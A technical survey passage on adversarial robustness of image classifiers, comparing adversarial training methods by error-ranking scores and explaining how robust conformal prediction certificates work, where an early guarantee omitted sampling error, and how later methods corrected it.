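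The uncertainty score in this comparison is AUGRC. At each rejection rate, it counts the share of all test images that the system accepts and mislabels, then averages over the rates, so lower is better. At 50% accuracy, a perfect ranking of errors gives 12.5% and a random one 25%. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 with basic augmentation, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
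|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 2.2 | 10.7 |

EV-AT is about three points more accurate on clean images and ranks its errors better, but IKL-AT leads by 0.8 points on attacked images. The comparison also shows why label accuracy can't replace a measure of uncertainty. Averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%) but has a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0 against 7.9).

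Removing one component at a time gives the closest baselines. With AugMix, a different augmentation, EV-AT averages 71.5% over clean and attacked images. Removing the weight perturbation lowers the average to 68.5%, below IKL-AT's 69.1%. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowers it to 69.6%. Much of the advantage over standard adversarial training therefore comes from the weight perturbation, which has nothing to do with uncertainty, while the evidential loss contributes about two points.

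The evaluation attacks target only the predicted label. With AugMix, EV-AT's AUROC for telling its errors from its correct predictions rises from 83.6% on clean images to 95.9% under AutoAttack, probably because AutoAttack stops as soon as the label is wrong. This makes AutoAttack a poor test of the uncertainty estimate, since errors become easier to detect.

PGD runs for all 100 steps. It leaves more labels correct than AutoAttack, yet IKL-AT's AUGRC with AugMix rises from 12.3 to 14.0. Sournac and colleagues also reported this test using the plain entropy of the prediction as the score for every method. With that score, EV-AT's AUGRC was 13.2 with AugMix and 13.1 with Cutout, another augmentation, while TRADES-AWP's was 13.3 and 13.4. The 0.1 difference with AugMix is far smaller than the variation between TRADES-AWP's training runs.

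None of these attacks is designed to make a wrong label look certain. EV-AT's training attack already targets the Dirichlet outputs, so a natural next test would be to run Feng and colleagues' PGD+ on EV-AT, TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT.

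## Check robustness claims that come with a guarantee

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. A certificate is a proof of a lower bound that holds for every attack within a stated radius. But the guarantee doesn't apply if the code computes a different quantity from the one in the proof, as happened with conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction works

A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. A larger set means more uncertainty. The method works with any classifier, but it needs a calibration set of labelled images not used in training.

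Each pair of image and label gets a score that is high when the label fits the image badly. A common choice is one minus the probability the classifier gives the label. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ calibration images, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores of their true labels are sorted from lowest to highest. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

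Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The table shows the result for a picture of a cat before and after an attack.

| Label | Score before | In the set? | Score after | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45 | Yes | 0.80 | No |
| Dog | 0.65 | Yes | 0.28 | Yes |
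| Fox | 0.90 | No | 0.92 | No |

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Eight of these places are at or below the threshold, which gives the 80%. This argument holds even for an inaccurate classifier, which produces larger sets.

An attacker chooses the altered image so that its true label scores badly, so the ten places are no longer equally likely. In the example, the set also shrinks from two labels to one, so the predictor looks more certain while it is wrong. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured coverage under PGD attacks when the target coverage was 90%. It fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

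### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues repaired the method with randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's output for an image with the average of its outputs over many noisy copies of that image. If an attack changes the image by much less than the noise does, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap heavily, so the two averages must be close.

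Let $S(x, y)$ be the original score, between 0 and 1, and let $v$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed score is

$$\tilde S(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_v[S(x + v, y)]\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of $\epsilon$ can't raise this score by more than $\epsilon/\sigma$. Gendler and colleagues therefore added $\epsilon/\sigma$ to the threshold. Any true label that would have been in the set for the unaltered image is then also in the set for the altered one.

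They usually set $\sigma$ to twice the radius, so the threshold rises by 0.5. If the scores in the example are averages over noise, the threshold of 0.70 becomes $\Phi^{-1}(0.70) = 0.52$ on the new scale. Adding 0.5 gives 1.02, which corresponds to an average score of 0.85. The set then contains every label with an average probability of at least 0.15, instead of at least 0.30.

Smoothing still gives a guarantee without the higher threshold, but a weaker one. An attacker can't raise a score of 0.51 or less above 0.70. Seven of the nine calibration scores are that low, so coverage under attack is at least 70%.

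More noise reduces $\epsilon/\sigma$ but makes the images harder to recognise. Networks trained and tested on CIFAR-10 without noise were 90% accurate, compared with 75% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 48% at $\sigma = 1$. A network trained without noise can't be used instead, because its prediction sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

In the experiments, smoothing alone brought coverage under attack to between 87% and 88%, and the higher threshold raised it to slightly above 90%. The attack was a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers.

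### The missing sampling error

The proof concerns the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so the code estimated it by averaging over 256 noisy copies of each image, or 64 on ImageNet. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the guarantee ignored the difference between this estimate and the exact average. Even if the exact average stays below the raised threshold, the estimate can exceed it, and the true label then drops out of the set.

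Certificates for ordinary classifiers normally include this step. A smoothed classifier returns the most common label among the noisy copies. If a share $p$ of all possible copies gets that label, no $\ell_2$ change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result. If 100 copies are drawn and all get the same label, taking $p = 1$ would give an infinite radius. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard interval for a share estimated from yes-or-no results, instead gives a lower bound of 0.933 on $p$, with a 0.1% risk of error. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is then 0.75. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that the usual practice is to draw 100,000 copies at this level of risk.

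Gendler and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but it holds only for a finite number of calibration images, not for a finite number of noisy copies. They mention a bound on the sampling error as future work, and they found that using more than 256 copies hardly changed the coverage. Yan and colleagues agree that the method works well in experiments. However, experiments can't fix the flaw in the proof, because a guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

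Adding the missing bound is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration score. With 10,000 calibration images and 99.9% confidence in each estimate, the probability that all the bounds hold could be as low as $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.005%.

### The correction and its price

Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, as long as the calibration and test scores come from the same procedure. They then had to bound only two sampling errors, one for the unaltered test image and one for its altered version.

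Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound. With $N$ noisy copies, an estimate exceeds the exact average by more than $b$ with a probability of at most $\beta$, where

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{2N}}$$

The same limit holds in the other direction. For $N = 256$ and $\beta = 0.001$, $b$ is 0.116. Halving it takes four times as many copies. If $\hat S$ is the estimated score and $\tau$ the threshold from calibration, the corrected set contains every label $k$ with

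$$\hat S(\tilde x, k) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau + b) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big) + b$$

Calibration also has to use a target coverage of $1 - \alpha + 2\beta$, to allow for the chance that one of the two bounds fails.

In the example, the threshold of 0.70 first rises to 0.816. The allowance for the attack raises it to 0.919, and the second error term to 1.035. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label. The same happens for any initial threshold above about 0.64, even before the small increase in target coverage.

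The same thing happened in the experiments. The corrected baseline returned all the labels on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected sets had contained 2.1 labels on average. Yan and colleagues then developed two ways to shrink the sets:

- Post-training transformation (PTT) changes the scale of the scores. It replaces each score with its rank among 500 held-out scores, then stretches the scale around the threshold. Fewer scores then lie just above the threshold, so raising it adds fewer labels.
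- Robust conformal training (RCT) simulates the whole procedure while the network is learning and penalises large sets.

On ImageNet they also needed a tighter error bound that uses the measured variance of the noisy scores. The table gives the average number of labels per set at a target coverage of 90%.

| Dataset | Corrected baseline | With PTT | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
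| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 (PTT and RCT) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.1 (PTT and sharper bound) |

On CIFAR-10, most of the lost precision was recovered without giving up the guarantee. Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the average further, to 1.8 labels. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) caution in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that PTT depends heavily on how well the held-out images represent the calibration set.

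One method uses software to calculate limits on a network's outputs for all inputs within a given radius. It doesn't rely on sampling, so its guarantee has no sampling error, and it works for several norms. However, it needs the network's weights, and its CIFAR-10 example uses a radius of only 0.02.

### Fewer samples and smaller sets

Some later results still lacked the correction. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced tighter bounds on the scores but reported its ImageNet results without allowing for sampling error. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) allowed for this error and found that the 2024 method returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% coverage target, even with 2,000 noisy copies per image.

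Their own method, BinCP, checks only whether each noisy copy passes a fixed score threshold. This turns the estimate into a count of yes-or-no answers, for which the Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter than Hoeffding's bound. If all of 150 copies pass, the true share is at least 95.5% by Clopper–Pearson and 84.8% by Hoeffding, at the same 0.1% risk of error. BinCP gives small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, whereas the earlier method's sets grew sharply with fewer than 2,000. At the small radius that Jeary and colleagues used, BinCP's sets were about half the size of theirs.

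Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one. Their method, RCP1, applies the smoothing bound to coverage instead of to each score. An attack cannot lower coverage from $c$ to below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(c) - \epsilon/\sigma)$. Guaranteeing 90% coverage when $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5 therefore requires calibrating for 96.3%. RCP1 doesn't estimate anything from repeated noise, so it has no sampling error to correct.

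On ImageNet, RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With a large image model, RCP1 processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours. But RCP1's set for any one image depends more on chance. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

Certificates for single labels are moving in the same direction. *RRISE*, from June 2026, trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities, then uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into certified radii. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a cheap test in place of the full certificate. They calibrate it so that, on average, it approves a label that an attack has changed for at most 5% of inputs. These are their results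 on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14:

| Method | Network runs per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it refuses | 829 | 72.4% |

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for each certified image, apart from a small risk of sampling error, while the low-compute test only limits the error rate over many images.

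### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal coverage is also an average over inputs. If 80% of images are easy and have 97.5% coverage, the rest can have only 60% and overall coverage is still 90%. With the simple score used above, Gendler and colleagues found that coverage on CIFAR-10 varied greatly between classes and tended to be too low for birds, cats, deer and dogs. Another score gave more even coverage across classes but larger prediction sets.

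The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration images and a target of 90%, actual coverage typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another. The calibration images must also be unaltered, unless the proof explicitly allows for tampering, as the one in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* does.

A guarantee for one norm may offer little protection in another. Under Cullen and colleagues' conversion rule, an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ on an input with $d$ values covers every $\ell_\infty$ change only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.125 that Gendler and Yan used covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 0.6/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. The smaller guarantee is still useful, since $\ell_2$ attacks with a radius of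 0.125 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 90% to 27%, but readers can't compare it directly with results at 8/255.

Useless sets can also satisfy a coverage guarantee. A predictor that ignores the image and returns all labels 90% of the time and no labels otherwise has exactly 90% coverage under any attack. Average set size can also mislead. With 1,000 classes, a predictor that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest averages about 500 labels. Another that always returns 100 labels has a much smaller average, but Zargarbashi and colleagues consider it less usable. They also report the share of sets with fewer than five labels, and check that coverage doesn't drop for small sets.

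An attacker who wants needless rejections may even aim for large prediction sets. Bao, Dang and colleagues designed such an attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. A coverage guarantee doesn't prevent it, because adding labels to a set never lowers coverage.

Certificates for single labels have a different limitation in that they don't show whether the label is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would get a certificate everywhere but be useless. In the ImageNet results above, randomised smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, but its certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels, was 56.1%. An image that an attacker has already altered by more than the radius can also get a certificate for its wrong label.

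### Checks for a certified claim

| Question | What to look for | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| What does the proof guarantee? | An unchanged label or a set with the true label, for each input or on average | The paper only says "provably robust" |
| Does it cover the worst change? | A bound for every change within the radius | The bound is an average over random changes |
| Does the code compute what the proof assumes? | The number of noisy copies and an explicit error term | The proof uses an exact average and the code a sample |
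| Is the risk of error included? | A higher coverage target, or a stated failure probability | The authors drew more copies after seeing the result, without a method that allows it |
| Which attacks does it cover? | The norm and radius, converted to the norm that matters | A comparison between radii in different norms |
| Where do the calibration data come from? | Unaltered images from the same source as the test images, kept out of training | The images come from the training set |
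| Is the noise new each time? | Fresh random draws for every query | A fixed random seed that an attacker could learn |
| Are the outputs useful? | The distribution of set sizes, or certified accuracy | Only coverage, or only the share of images certified |
| Does it survive an attack? | Coverage or accuracy under a strong attack | The result is clearly below the guarantee |

If the last check fails, the proof, the code or the attack contains an error. Passing it doesn't show that the proof is correct. The method of Gendler and colleagues kept its coverage above 90% under attack even though its guarantee was invalid.
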